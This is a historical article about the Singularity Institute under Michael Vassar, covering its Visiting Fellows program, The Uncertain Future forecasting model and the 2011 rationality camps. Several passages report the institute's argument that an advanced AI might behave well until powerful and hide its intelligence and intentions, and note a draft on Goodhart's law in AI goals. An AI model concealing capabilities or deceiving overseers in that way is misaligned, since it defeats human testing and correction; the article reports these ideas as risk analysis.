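# Michael Vassar's presidency of the Singularity Institute: the Visiting Fellows program and the 2011 rationality camps

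## What was the Singularity Institute, and what did Michael Vassar want to do as its president?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the risks of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, co-founded it in 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Michael Vassar was its president from early 2009 to January 2012. In those years the institute housed volunteers as Visiting Fellows and, in the summer of 2011, ran two residential courses in rationality: a one-week minicamp and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp. The people involved used "rationality" to mean the skills of forming accurate beliefs and reaching one's goals. In 2012 the institute spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

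### From the intelligence explosion to Friendly AI

The institute's central worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave the institute's version of the argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They granted that the easiest improvements would come first and that returns might then diminish, but they still expected the process to be quick because they thought the obstacle to powerful AI was software, not hardware. By the time someone wrote the right software, there might be more than enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

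According to this argument, even an AI without malice could be dangerous, because people need scarce resources to live and an AI pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for those resources. Such an AI might also behave well until it was powerful, since people would destroy it if it misbehaved earlier. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that governments could enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because it would be so valuable to whoever had it. They wanted researchers to build "Friendly AI" instead, an AI whose benevolent motives would stay the same as it rewrote itself.

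They thought this was possible in principle because they distinguished what an agent achieves from what it is trying to achieve. Nobody could prove from the code of Deep Blue, the chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who read the code could see that it searched for winning positions. To explain how an AI's motives could stay stable, they asked the reader to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses the pill. Similarly, an AI that could foresee the results of changing its own goals should usually refuse to change them. The hard part was choosing the right goals to begin with, because human values are too complicated to write down as a list. The AI might have to learn them by studying people.

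The institute was tiny. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, and others from the institute. They told him it had four full-time employees: Yudkowsky at about $80,000 a year, Vassar at $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey at about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon at $36,000. Total spending was around $500,000 a year, leaving more than half for the fellows and everything else. Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Both sides treated these figures as rough. By September 2011 the institute had eight full-time staff, at a combined cost of $368,000 a year, according to MIRI's 2011 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, a newly hired researcher.

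### Why an AI-risk group cared about rationality

The institute argued that people could not count on learning from failure with a smarter-than-human AI, as engineers can when a bridge collapses. Muehlhauser told the interviewer that people might not know an AI was dangerous until it was too late, because a sufficiently intelligent one would hide both its intelligence and its intentions. A reassuring test result would then prove little. Researchers would have to reason correctly before the decisive experiment, on a subject where people have had no experience to train their intuition. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore listed knowledge of the biases that distort thinking about catastrophes, and better forecasting methods, among the research worth starting early.

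That is a decent reason for a few researchers to think carefully, but it is a weaker reason to teach a wider public, and it leaves open whether careful thinking can be taught. The more practical motive for the wider effort was that too few people took the institute's case seriously. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay for the community blog LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that "after years of bogging down" he had turned to "creating rationalists". He thought it took a little more rationality than usual to see the point of a cause like his, even as a sympathetic bystander. He expected many of the people he trained to support other causes, and said this was fine.

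LessWrong opened in 2009 with Yudkowsky's earlier essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, as its first material. Muehlhauser called its community "an indispensable source of human and financial capital" for the institute. He was an example himself, since the staff had noticed him through his popular posts there. A fundraising drive in summer 2011 raised $250,000 from a much broader base than one investor. No gift exceeded $25,000, and more than 40 people gave at least $1,000. But MIRI did not separate LessWrong readers from other donors, so it is unclear how much the site's community gave, and donating is not evidence that someone reasons better than before.

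In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker for the institute said that it had spent most of its history on activities such as strategic research, community-building and rationality training, which other groups had since taken on.

### Vassar's path to the presidency

Vassar came to AI through nanotechnology. He went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry, worked in several biology laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and then turned to economics and business. According to *Michael Vassar*, an early biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, he had concluded that the world since the First World War, viewed as a single collective intelligence, was "dying", and that important progress would have to come from small groups of individuals. The same biography describes him as supporting the institute's Friendly AI proposal but having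 doubts about how realistic it was.

At that time Vassar divided his time between a music licensing company, SirGroovy.com, and fundraising for the institute, for which he raised a $200,000 challenge grant in 2007. In February 2009 he introduced himself as president in a letter to supporters, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*. (The online copy uses "MIRI" throughout because someone later replaced the institute's old name with the new one.) He listed an MBA from Drexel University, work at the insurance firm Aon, Peace Corps service in Kazakhstan and a paper on the risks of molecular manufacturing, written with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He told volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers to contact him instead of Tyler Emerson, their previous contact.

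Most of the letter is about research. Vassar wanted to keep building up the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and to get more research done inside and outside the institute. He would look for promising outside scholars to support with grants. His model was Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who had won a prize from the institute's Canadian arm for work on machine superintelligence. Vassar would also recruit talented Research Fellows to work at the institute. He wanted the research published and better explained to the supporters who paid for it.

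He described two projects as "indirect, meta-level contributions". One was forecasting software. A user would enter judgments about particular future technologies and scenarios, and the program would show where they contradicted one another, so that the user could settle on a consistent set of probabilities. Salamon and several others had finished the content and algorithms, and only the interface remained. The other was a survey of expert opinion, academic and otherwise, on when advanced AI might arrive and how risky it would be.

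The letter contains no plan for rationality courses, so the 2011 camps were apparently not part of what Vassar set out to do as president. The closest thing in it is the forecasting program, which was meant to make people's reasoning more consistent, but it was a tool for people planning around future technology.

### What he said in public

The Summit gave Vassar his largest audience. He described it in a podcast interview on 23 September 2009, shortly before that year's event (The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, *SGU Episode 218*, 2009). He said the Summit had begun in 2006 and had attracted speakers such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

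They then discussed how anyone could keep a self-improving AI from deciding that humanity was irrelevant. The host assumed that the answer lay in constraints. Vassar disagreed, saying that to constrain such a machine, "in the most general sense", was "suicide". Its makers would specify everything about it, he said, so they should give it the right preferences, and then it would not need constraints. The host objected that the machine might drift as it rewrote itself. Vassar answered that a change of goals is never an improvement by the standard of the goals one already has, so an AI that wanted ice cream would not come to want chocolate candy, however smart it got. The host said that it might still decide that the best way to make ice cream was out of human brains. Vassar agreed that it might. The AI therefore had to want whatever humans value, he said, and it would probably have to find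 that out by looking at human brains.

This is the Gandhi argument again, and Vassar stated it more confidently than the research justified. Seventeen months later, the people Karnofsky interviewed still said that one of the main questions they were working on was how an AI could keep rewriting itself "while holding a constant overall goal".

Vassar was blunter with journalists. He told Myers (2009), who covered the 2009 Summit for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*, that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". More than 800 people attended that event. Myers also spoke to a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away and said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. A year later, Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quoted Vassar describing two futures, one in which robots kill "you and everyone you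 love" and one in which you live forever.

Vassar spent some of his effort explaining what the institute was not. In *michael vassar vs. weird things, round one*, Greg (2009) printed Vassar's complaints about a Weird Things blog post that had treated the Summit as part of Ray Kurzweil's business. Kurzweil was the inventor who made the word "Singularity" famous, and he sold books and advice on living longer. Vassar protested that the Summit wasn't Kurzweil's and didn't sell immortality. Greg replied that Kurzweil sat on the institute's board and appeared in all the advertising, and asked why Kurzweil was there at all if Vassar wanted distance from him. The question was fair, and Vassar didn't answer it in that exchange.

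In the *Rationality* essay, Yudkowsky credited an insight about fundraising to "a certain person who was taking over as the president of a certain organization", almost certainly Vassar. The insight was that the organisation had had little luck telling people "This is the best thing you can do", while the X Prize Foundation, which awards prizes for feats of technology, had done very well by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do".

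On 7 December 2010 Vassar gave a pitch at Breakthrough Philanthropy, an evening event in San Francisco where the X Prize Foundation also presented. According to the Santa Fe Institute, eight nonprofits presented their work to about 300 Silicon Valley entrepreneurs at the invitation of Thiel's foundation. Vassar spent much of his time on nutrition. He described artificial intelligence as the scientific method specified precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. He argued that a person who understands the theory of AI therefore knows what sound scientific thinking looks like and can identify the scientists who practise it. He said the Singularity Institute would hire such scientists over the next few years, the senior ones for summer sessions and the junior ones mostly full-time. He thought a dozen of each would be plenty to lay the foundations of a real science of nutrition, and said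 this was more people than physics had needed.

Vassar posted the videos on LessWrong a week later. Even there, one reader asked whether the institute was now going into nutrition science, though others took the nutrition material as an example. Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010), an account by the head of another technology nonprofit who was in the hall, rated the four-minute pitches better than expected, and the Singularity Institute's as the only one that "didn't work at all for me". The writer gave no reason and was already unenthusiastic about Kurzweil's ideas, so this is weak evidence about the talk, though the talk was still a strange way to ask for money for AI safety.

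### The Persistent Problems Group

Two months after the talk, Murray and his colleagues told Karnofsky that Vassar was working on an idea he called the Persistent Problems Group. He planned to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the academic literature on practical subjects that many people care about but few understand, such as diet. The panel would explain to readers what the research had and had not established. It was also meant to show that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world".

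Murray added a written comment describing a considerably larger project. As he understood it, the group would run experiments as well as review literature. Established experts would work with it on and off, while promising young scientists would work full-time, free from teaching and grant applications, among people who expected them to do revolutionary science. This is close to what Vassar had described on stage, and it is a research institute rather than a review panel. The project lacked the funding it needed, and Vassar had not decided whether it would belong to the Singularity Institute.

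The idea explains a lot about what Vassar wanted. The staff said he was interested in organising good thinkers to solve important problems beyond AI, which fits his old belief in small groups. It would also have been a real test, because outsiders can judge advice on diet but not a theory of Friendly AI. I expect the results would have been unclear, though.

If a panel of eminent nutritionists had produced a good review, most people would have credited the nutritionists rather than the skill of whoever picked them.

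### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky had followed the institute for some time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), written after he talked with Vassar, Karnofsky praised him as someone who thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. He agreed that AI carried enormous risks, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he added that projects expected to produce some tangible result in the short or medium term are more accountable and more likely to succeed.

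By February 2011 Karnofsky's objection was sharper. He told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he doubted the team. His view of the institute depended on whether its people had "rare insights, capabilities, and general rationality", and he thought people with those qualities should be able to achieve things that would impress an outsider. He saw few such achievements. The institute had no patents or commercial products, and its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. Well-known people spoke at the Summit, but few of them endorsed the mission. He also thought that aiming for such achievements would give the staff a way to test themselves without relying only on their own intuitions.

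The staff named two endorsers, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had become a donor after spending several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and finding none. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals, and that the Persistent Problems Group would be another way to show their competence. They attributed their thin record partly to changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language, Flare, but dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. They were wary of patents and products because knowledge useful for building AI in general might help someone build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed, but said they might change their minds.

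Some of the institute's supporters had argued that even a minuscule chance of saving the world justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument as a "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. The staff agreed with him and said they did not rely on the argument.

The objection has a limit, since four salaried people working on an obscure theoretical problem might have little to show for years even if they were very good. But the institute claimed that rationality is a general skill, useful well beyond AI, and such a skill ought to produce visible results somewhere. The staff more or less conceded this, calling Karnofsky's view a "fair perspective as an outsider" and saying they were working to prove themselves. In January 2012, when a reader asked whether he had changed his mind, Karnofsky replied on the GiveWell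 blog that he still endorsed the three bullet points of his 2010 post, including that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

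## What was the Visiting Fellows program, who took part and what did they do?

Karnofsky wanted results that an outsider could judge, but the institute's four salaried staff could produce only a limited number. The Visiting Fellows program, which ran from June 2009 to March 2011, was one way to get more help. Volunteers lived and worked with the staff in the San Francisco Bay Area for one week to three months, and the institute paid their living costs.

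### How it began and ended

The institute took in its first summer interns in 2008, before Vassar was president. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) reports that 15 LessWrong readers spent the following summer in a big house in Santa Clara, with whiteboards and a set of projects meant to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). She posted the call in December 2009 to announce that the institute would now take people on a rolling basis. She wrote of her own time with the group that "it felt like I was learning to think".

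Salamon handled the applications at first. She was still the contact in May 2010, when the institute advertised places for that summer in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). Murray was running the program by February 2011, when Karnofsky interviewed the staff, so he probably took over between those dates. Someone replaced Salamon's email address with Murray's in the December 2009 call, but the change is undated.

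Murray told Karnofsky that the "current incarnation" of the program would finish at the end of March 2011 and that a Rationality Boot Camp would follow in June. The institute said in its announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, that it wanted to "try something different" after more than a year of hosting fellows.

### Getting in

Salamon required fellows to be able to get things done, to aspire seriously to rationality, and to be passionate about reducing existential risk. Salamon also listed many optional strengths, including management experience, writing skill, extraversion, "dazzling brilliance" at maths or philosophy, and any way of thinking that differed from the typical LessWrong reader's. Applicants only had to send a short email explaining why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence that they could do it.

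She worried much more about missing good people than about reading bad applications. She knew of more than one brilliant person who had never written to the institute because they feared they weren't good enough. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote. She wanted such people to apply anyway and let the institute "be the one to say 'no'". Readers seem to have responded to the plea. Under the 2010 call, one after another commented "email sent", and other readers upvoted the comments, which some took as a way of encouraging the timid.

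Salamon had asked people to leave the rejecting to the institute, but the institute did not always reply to applicants. In the comments on *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), the announcement of the one-week course, someone who had applied for a fellowship complained that the application "ended up with silence". This person had since applied to the Boot Camp and heard nothing about that either. One complaint doesn't show how common this was.

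Another reader questioned why the 2010 call listed "a tendency to win math competitions" as a plus. The reader had taught high school students and found that competition winners often attempted only the problems they were confident of solving, and struggled with unfamiliar ones. The worry is reasonable, because the institute worked on problems with no known solutions, but the call also listed start-up experience and skill at building a community.

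Fellows got room and board, and airfare if they needed it. Salamon offered no other stipend in 2009. By February 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month, which would come to $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's spending. Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about who was paid. According to one sentence, all the fellows and Murray got $1,500 a month on top of room and board. According to another, two sentences later, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk got the money, and the rest got just room and board. The second version is probably right, since it fits Salamon's terms.

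### What the fellows worked on

In December 2009 Salamon listed projects ranging from editing the LessWrong wiki to planning a popular book. The more theoretical ones concerned decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". She also wanted academic papers on questions such as how quickly AI would take off and which goals an AI would easily come to have.

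Daily life was less orderly than the list suggests. One volunteer, who stayed for a month in the summer of 2010, did whatever needed doing that day, including teaching someone to program in C, working on an application to the National Science Foundation, proofreading and helping to prepare the Summit. The volunteer also drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. This law, from economics, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. For example, if a central bank notices that unemployment falls when inflation rises, and then raises inflation to create jobs, the relationship may disappear. The draft argued that AIs face a version of this problem, and that it gets worse as they become more powerful. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants to give an AI a measurable goal, since a powerful AI will strongly optimize whatever it is measuring.

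The volunteer left newly convinced that AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, was a fundamental advance in AI theory. The volunteer had also come to believe that climate models matter mainly for what they predict about nuclear war, since even a small one might ruin harvests around the world for a decade.

A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of vacation in the program in 2009, working on the Summit's website and on forecasting software, and reading a lot. In 2010 Yudkowsky came looking for help with his book on rationality, because he had slowed down without the constant feedback he used to get on his blog essays. A fellow sat with him while he wrote, and Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day. By early 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness in an AI. They were also thinking about why we see no signs of alien civilisations,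 and what this implies for humanity's chances of colonising the stars. Murray added that they were formalising and revising "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence, instead of choosing again each time it learns something.

Some of this work became papers. The fullest list for 2009 is in Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's finances by a LessWrong reader with no connection to it. He copied the list from the institute under the heading of work by its "fellows", but it includes work by both staff and visitors, and several of the ten items are talks by Yudkowsky, Salamon and the research director Ben Goertzel. Visiting Fellows wrote or co-wrote at least two of the items. De Blanc wrote a paper on whether expected utility, the quantity an ideal agent is supposed to maximise, converges for a universal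 AI. Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson were co-authors of a conference paper on forecasting AI. Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, also wrote papers on machine ethics with Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton.

That was a respectable year for a new program with unpaid volunteers, but the next year went less well. In 2010 the institute raised money using a list of papers it hoped to produce. In 2011 one of its researchers admitted that the staff had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them, through the fellows program or otherwise. Versions of many of the papers eventually appeared, after long delays. An outside author took on one of them, about philanthropy and AI risk, and never delivered it.

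### The Uncertain Future

McCabe and Nelson's paper described The Uncertain Future, a web program for estimating when human-level AI might arrive and the forecasting software Vassar had mentioned in his letter to supporters. The fellows program was only partly responsible for it. The Singularity Institute's notes to the code, *Uncertain Future*, list seven people who did most of the development in the summer of 2008: Rayhawk, Salamon, McCabe, Nelson, Michael Anissimov, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. In December 2009, the month the institute announced the software's release, the projects Salamon offered to fellows included editing and publicising it.

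Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each described a single future, usually without probabilities. People, even experts, tend to put too much confidence in a scenario they can easily picture. So in The Uncertain Future the user answers several narrower questions, giving a range of possibilities for each, and the program calculates what the answers imply together.

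It begins with AI that copies the human brain. For each year up to 2070, the program multiplies three probabilities, as the developers explain in *A5 Math*:

P(brain-like AI) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge of the brain)

If a user's answers for 2030 came to 90%, 60% and 50%, the program would give a 27% chance of brain-like AI by that year.

The user enters the first number directly, and it stays the same in every year. The user also gives a best guess for the year when neuroscience will have learned enough about the brain, and says how uncertain the guess is. The software turns this into a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has a long tail of late dates. The distribution starts at 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began.

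Hardware takes more work. The program has to estimate whether the best-funded project could afford a big enough computer, which is true if

computing power per dollar × dollars available > computing power needed.

The user gives a range for the money available and a range for the computing power needed, and both stay fixed over time. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially, following Moore's law, then levels off around when the user expects the law to fail. Dividing the power needed by the money available gives a threshold, and the chance of enough hardware in a given year is the chance that computing power per dollar has passed it.

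Next the user estimates when someone might build AI without copying the brain. The developers explain on a help page, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, that the program treats the two routes as independent, so it can't just add their probabilities. If the chance of brain-like AI by 2030 is 27% and the chance of AI that doesn't copy the brain is 20%, the chance of neither is 0.73 × 0.80, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of at least one.

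The program next accounts for catastrophes that could stop research. The user estimates the yearly rate of major nuclear wars in 2010 and in 2070, with some uncertainty, and the program fills in the years between. *A8 Math* describes an extra random number for how prone to disaster the world is. This number stays the same throughout, so a world that is unusually dangerous in 2010 is still unusually dangerous, by the standards of the time, in 2070. The program averages over all the values the number could take. It does the same for other catastrophes, then combines the two risks without counting twice the cases in which both happen.

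The last questions are about making researchers smarter, for instance by selecting embryos over many generations. The program treats this as time running faster. In the example in *A9 Math*, AI would have arrived in 2060, but smarter scientists do ten extra years' worth of work by 2050, so it arrives then. Since nobody knows how large the effect would be, the program uses a range of speed-ups. It also accounts for the chance that a catastrophe halts progress. It then gives the probability of human-level AI by each year, and a final graph shows the chance that AI or a catastrophe has disrupted civilisation by that year.

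The developers acknowledged in the program's *Frequently Asked Questions* that its biggest weakness was treating the user's uncertainties as independent when they aren't. For example, if a working copy of a brain had to include every neuron, the hardware and the knowledge required would both increase. Similarly, someone who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the others. As a result, the model gives too little probability to very early and very late dates.

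A program like this can show users what their beliefs imply, but not whether those beliefs are any good. It can also help two people find the belief on which they disagree. The developers warned that people who make up probabilities are usually overconfident, and that they stay too close to the program's defaults. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users, the scenario they had thought of as the main one turned out to have less than half of the total probability. That is useful to know, but the paper contains no test of whether anyone forecast better afterwards.

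### Was it worth the money?

The staff told Karnofsky that the program had mostly been a way to bring in interesting people for a few months and had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". They gave no figures, and it is hard to know which donations to count, because someone who gave money after a stay might have given it anyway.

Reinhart's May 2011 review of the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 is the closest thing to an outside check. He found that the institute had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008. He thought 2009, when the fellows program began, was cheaper and more productive than the year before. Officers' pay had fallen while spending on programs had grown. But the institute relied heavily on a few large donors, lacked the reserves to cover a year of operation, and had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, which it was trying to recover through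 the courts.

This evidence doesn't establish what the fellows program was worth. The filings combine its costs with those of the Summit and other activities, and Reinhart asked the institute to itemise them. He also asked how donors could verify the value of its core research. He nevertheless decided to give more than he had already pledged. Reinhart had never been a fellow, but he had become interested in supporting the institute after reading about the fellows program and the Boot Camp, so the program helped bring in his donation.

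Former fellows were enthusiastic. One commented on the 2010 call that they had "learned a hell of a lot" the previous summer and had come away understanding the field of AI risk "rather than just guessing". Others said that the ideas they encountered there still shaped their work, or that they had never met such smart and dedicated people. I would not put much weight on this praise, because these people had chosen to spend weeks at the institute at its expense and were commenting on its own recruitment posts, which disappointed fellows were less likely to read.

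There is better evidence that the program helped the institute find staff. De Blanc was a Visiting Fellow in 2009 and a research fellow by February 2011, and Muehlhauser, later the institute's executive director, also began as a visiting fellow. A stay of several weeks lets an employer see how someone works, which an interview doesn't. In *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, the institute also cited "the old visiting fellows program" as evidence that a week spent training people to be more rational and effective could be "fruitful", although the fellows had mostly come to work on projects.

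## What did the 2011 minicamp and Boot Camp teach, and is there evidence that they worked?

The one-week minicamp, which ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011, was a late addition. The institute had rented a house for the ten-week Boot Camp, and the rental turned out to include a free week at the start. Several LessWrong readers had said they couldn't spare ten weeks, so Salamon used the free week for a shorter course.

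### The minicamp

Salamon taught it with Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The institute received 112 applications for just over 20 places and chose 25 people. It paid for their room, board and teaching, and for a few of their flights, because it hoped that some would later do research on existential risk or donate to the institute.

The plan was for two three-hour sessions a day. Eight sessions were for rationality and five were for social skills, including body language, clothes and the courage to talk to people. Only three were for existential risk, even though that was the institute's reason for paying. Reinhart, the LessWrong reader who had reviewed the institute's accounts, attended and thought the staff went almost too light on the subject.

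The rationality sessions covered topics including Fermi calculations, in which you estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying rough guesses about its parts, and the use of Bayes' theorem in daily life. The organisers said in comments on Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), which announced the following year's courses, that many people liked an exercise on the value of information, meaning how much better you can expect to do if you learn something before choosing.

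To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a commuter thinks there is a 25% chance that a new route to work is 6 minutes faster than her usual one and a 75% chance that it is 4 minutes slower. If she switched blindly, she would lose 1.5 minutes a trip on average (0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 4 = −1.5), so she should keep her old route. If she finds out first, she will switch only if the new route is faster, and her average gain is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 minutes a trip. Over 400 trips a year, that comes to 600 minutes, or ten hours. If finding out takes ten minutes, she should do it. But if she is moving house after four more trips, finding out would save her only 6 minutes on average, so she shouldn't bother. The participants practised paying attention to how much something costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

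Other sessions were about changing yourself. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who wrote on LessWrong as Academian, taught people to make themselves enjoy things they thought they should do. Reinhart applied this to practising the guitar. He listened to music he liked beforehand, surrounded himself with objects he was fond of, and drank a beer after three hours.

### Murray's plan for the Boot Camp

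In *Rationality Boot Camp*, Murray proposed a more ambitious program of ten weeks of training, six days a week, for what became a group of about ten. The participants would meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together. They would practise betting at the right odds and taking other people's information into account. They would learn to draw, both to notice details they usually missed and to discover that they could do something that had looked like a superpower. In "rejection therapy" they would make requests they expected people to refuse, to get over the fear of asking. Some would finish the summer at Burning Man, the desert festival. The institute would pay for everything, including airfare.

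Murray also promised to run A/B tests, giving some participants one exercise and the rest another, then comparing the results. He wanted to start a tradition of "evidence-based rationality training". This was the best idea in the plan, but ten people are far too few. With five in each group, a single comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if one exercise beats the other by about two standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top 2 or 3%, and hardly any exercise is that much better than another.

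One reader worried that someone could pass every test of rationality and still lack what the institute was looking for. American schools had spent years preparing pupils for standardised tests under the No Child Left Behind law. The reader argued that such tests miss a lot of what makes someone good at maths, such as recognising that a real problem can be turned into a mathematical one, and that rationality is harder to define than maths.

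Most of the objections were to the length and the military model. One reader calculated that ten weeks at eleven hours a day would be 660 hours, compared with 42 hours of class time in a typical college course. An army can fill that time with drill, but it wasn't clear that mental exercises could fill it too. The reader suggested running a one-week course first and learning from it. The institute did run one, but the Boot Camp's classes began on 8 June, four days after the minicamp ended, which left almost no time to learn from it.

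The same reader pointed out that armies deliberately make recruits suffer together to bond them, and asked whether Murray intended this. To the reader, monks seemed a more natural model for people who wanted to meditate and think. A former Visiting Fellow who had talked to Murray replied that the reader was taking the analogy too far. He said the point was that doing anything hard involves fear, frustration and other people's disapproval, and that participants should learn not to give up because of them.

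Another reader refused on principle to feel bound by anything she hadn't specifically agreed to, and asked whether participants could opt out of exercises. Others were blunter about the risk of a cult. The organisers hadn't settled the question, but one idea was to describe the activities in advance and give each participant a fixed number of "outs". That is better than nothing, but someone who has used up their outs still has to do the next exercise or make a scene, which is the kind of pressure the reader was worried about.

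### What the classes were like

One participant blogged about the opening sessions in *The first four days* (2011). On the first day Murray talked about meditation for about an hour, and the group then practised noticing their breath, physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. The afternoon covered nonviolent communication, a method of describing what you observe and feel without judging anyone. The blogger looked it up, found little research behind it, and thought the presenter's claims were much too strong.

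The blogger found rejection therapy more fun, but doubted that it was useful. The blogger asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops. Some others asked people on the streets of Berkeley for money. The blogger didn't want to become someone who could do that, because they didn't want to meet such people in the street themselves.

Salamon taught the first rationality session with trivia cards, using questions nobody could be expected to know, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. In the updating game, everyone guessed privately, shared their guesses and reasoning, guessed again and then checked the answer. The blogger noticed their own tendency to move too little towards other people's guesses, while others seemed to move too much. The group didn't keep proper records. Each round produced a first guess, a second guess and a correct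 answer, so if Salamon had written these down all summer, she could have checked whether the participants were getting better at learning from one another.

In another game, two people each picked an answer and defended it in a heated argument, to learn what rationalising feels like. The blogger and their partner found this impossible because neither could pretend to care about a fact they could look up in seconds. Someone at the minicamp had the same trouble with a similar game and said it felt nothing like real rationalisation. The blogger later caught themselves rationalising about other things, and thought that hearing the idea spelled out might have helped.

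Muehlhauser taught body language, starting with an exercise borrowed from Scientology in which two people stare into each other's eyes for 15 minutes. The blogger looked away five times and didn't see the point. Muehlhauser explained in the comments that people who are comfortable with strong eye contact can use it when it helps, such as when listening to someone or talking to a person of high status.

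The exercise the blogger found most illuminating was to give the real causes of a belief rather than a justification for it. For example, the blogger believed that some text was in Arial partly because they remembered disliking the previous font and clicking a button to change it. Looking at the font menu only after being challenged would provide a justification, since the menu had played no part in forming the belief.

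According to another participant, the camp settled into three to six hours of sessions a day. They covered cognitive biases, microeconomics, persuasion, cognitive behavioural therapy, entrepreneurship and philanthropy. They also included talks with Vassar, grouped with memory training, meditation and drawing under "brain contortions".

After the first few days, the blogger expected to enjoy the camp and to benefit from living with ten bright, interesting people, but was sceptical about learning much from the lessons. Salamon replied that it might be better to separate learning from judging, because she found it much harder to change how she thought while wondering whether a course was silly. She also said that rationality was in some ways easier to learn than to teach, and that nobody had exercises that would automatically improve a person's thinking. "If RBC works, it will work via you,"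 she wrote. Another commenter compared the blogger to someone who takes up daily walks and spends the first one analysing how unhelpful it seems.

This is good advice for a student. *Mind Charting II & Eliezer's Exercises* (2011), posted on the same blog two days later, describes how the writer made a lot of progress on one exercise, partly by noticing the urge to argue with the theory behind it and promising to come back to the argument later. But the advice makes the camp harder to evaluate. If the students have to make the exercises work, nobody can tell whether a student who learns nothing had bad exercises or didn't try hard enough. Salamon did say that she welcomed criticism, and that the institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programs.

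### What the minicamp's participants reported

On the last day of the minicamp, the participants filled in an anonymous survey. Salamon asked them to be accurate rather than positive, and published these results:

| Question (0 to 10) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
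| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Are you more skilled at changing your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |
| Are you more motivated to change them? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |

Participants clearly had a very good week. They gave their highest ratings to the week itself and the people they spent it with, and they were more confident that they wanted to improve than that they had improved. An inspiring week would probably produce these ratings whether or not it taught people to reason better.

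The testimonials from spring 2012 are more informative because almost a year had passed. Reinhart had practised the guitar for 415 hours, and at Valve, the video game company where he worked, he had introduced meetings to make predictions before launching a new feature. A participant who also taught a few sessions went from about 5 hours of research a day to 10 and changed dissertation adviser. Another sold a company and credited the planning system they had set up after the camp. The same participant kept in touch with almost all the others over Skype, and reported that nearly everyone had benefited noticeably and nobody had been harmed.

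When a reader said they distrusted anything without bad reviews, Salamon published the survey's anonymous answers about what hadn't worked. Participants also complained under *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* that the camp became disorganised towards the end and had too much material and too little practice. One person wanted a session on how to get things done among irrational people, for example by sometimes keeping quiet when your boss is wrong.

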